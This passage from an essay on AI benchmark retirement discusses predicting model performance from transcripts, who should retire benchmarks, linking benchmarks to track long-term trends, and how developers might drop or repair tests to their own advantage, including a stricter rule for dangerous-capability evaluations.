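Full transcripts of how models solved the problems may also be worth keeping. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used problems that the three best models of an earlier half-year had all solved, so scores on them could no longer separate strong models. It had a language model compare pairs of transcripts in which newer models had also answered correctly. These comparisons predicted the newer models' performance on harder problems with less than a fifth of the squared error of a guess based on the saturated scores.

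The method is not yet reliable enough to replace new tests. Comparisons calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared soon after. Hiding the models' written reasoning also made the errors roughly three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. Many companies do not release that reasoning, so outsiders may have to rely on them to archive it.

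### Who decides

Responsibility for retiring a benchmark can follow the rule in the *Standards*. The makers should repair the test, announce its faults and decide when to stop maintaining it. Anyone who adopted the scores for another purpose has to stop that use themselves. A legislator, for example, cannot wait for the makers to retire a benchmark that still works well for researchers.

Sometimes a benchmark's makers are unable to retire it. San Joaquin and colleagues imagine a university group that runs out of money after building a benchmark to test whether models can help synthesise controlled chemicals. A government safety institute asks the group to withdraw the benchmark, waits a fixed time for an answer, and then adds it to the institute's own list of retired benchmarks. In another scenario, the institute acts first because the matter is urgent. The group appeals, corrects the faults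 and publishes an improved version, which the institute then recommends. Independent experts would sit on the appeals board.

Such lists would be most useful to the EU if each entry named a use as well as a benchmark, for example "SWE-bench Verified, for comparing models that score above 75%". San Joaquin and colleagues also suggest barring models from the market if their developers tested them on deprecated benchmarks, to speed up the retirement of bad tests. That goes too far, because an outdated result does little harm when it appears next to sound ones with a clear warning, and a ban would discourage companies from publishing results that outsiders could still learn from. The "Flawed" label that Epoch AI puts on SWE-bench Verified is a milder solution.

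### Trend lines

Retiring a benchmark interrupts the data that researchers use to track progress over many years, which is why they object to it, but keeping a saturated benchmark can distort the trend more. A chart of MMLU scores from 2023 onwards shows progress slowing almost to nothing, mainly because the models had few sound questions left to get right.

Linking benchmarks can make it possible to track a long trend even when the tests change many times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, though the scores covered only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. No benchmark had to last for the whole period, as long as enough models had taken several benchmarks. The researchers excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They had to fix one benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, because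 shifting or stretching the whole scale would fit the data equally well. On this scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its scale probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet. *The Price of Intelligence* is least accurate for older models with few results. Researchers should avoid looking for a sudden acceleration across a change of test. METR's change of tasks was enough to shorten its estimate of the recent doubling time, and anyone who joined the old figures to the new ones without an overlap could have mistaken that for faster progress.

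### Inconvenient tests

A more worrying objection is that developers could use these criteria to get rid of tests on which their models do badly. They already choose which results to publish. San Joaquin and colleagues add that companies have little reason to give up a faulty benchmark that makes their models look good.

A developer that repairs a benchmark can give its own model an advantage even if every problem it removes is faulty. Suppose two models each solve 350 of 500 problems. The developer of model A reviews only the problems that A failed and removes 82 that are faulty, 20 of which model B had solved. A's score rises from 70% to 84%, but B's rises only to 79%. OpenAI chose the problems for its audit of Verified from those that its own o3 model had failed to solve consistently. That was a sensible way to find out why scores had stalled, and OpenAI did not rescore anyone's results.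 But an audit meant to produce a repaired benchmark should draw problems at random, or from the failures of several companies' models, as Brand and Denain did.

Rules fixed in advance would make it harder to drop a test for convenience. Akhtar and colleagues want benchmark makers to state, while designing a test, when they will revise or retire it. A developer that wants to stop reporting a benchmark could also be required to name the criterion it fails, publish the evidence, and report both the old and new tests for its next two models. If the old test is faulty, reporting two more results on it will do the developer little harm.

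Tests of dangerous abilities need a stricter rule, because a low score suits the developer. A model's failure on such a test is evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability. Once a model starts to pass, that evidence is gone, even if the developer truthfully calls the test saturated and retires it. The developer should then treat the danger as possible until a harder test or other good evidence rules it out, as Anthropic did when it strengthened its protections in May 2025.
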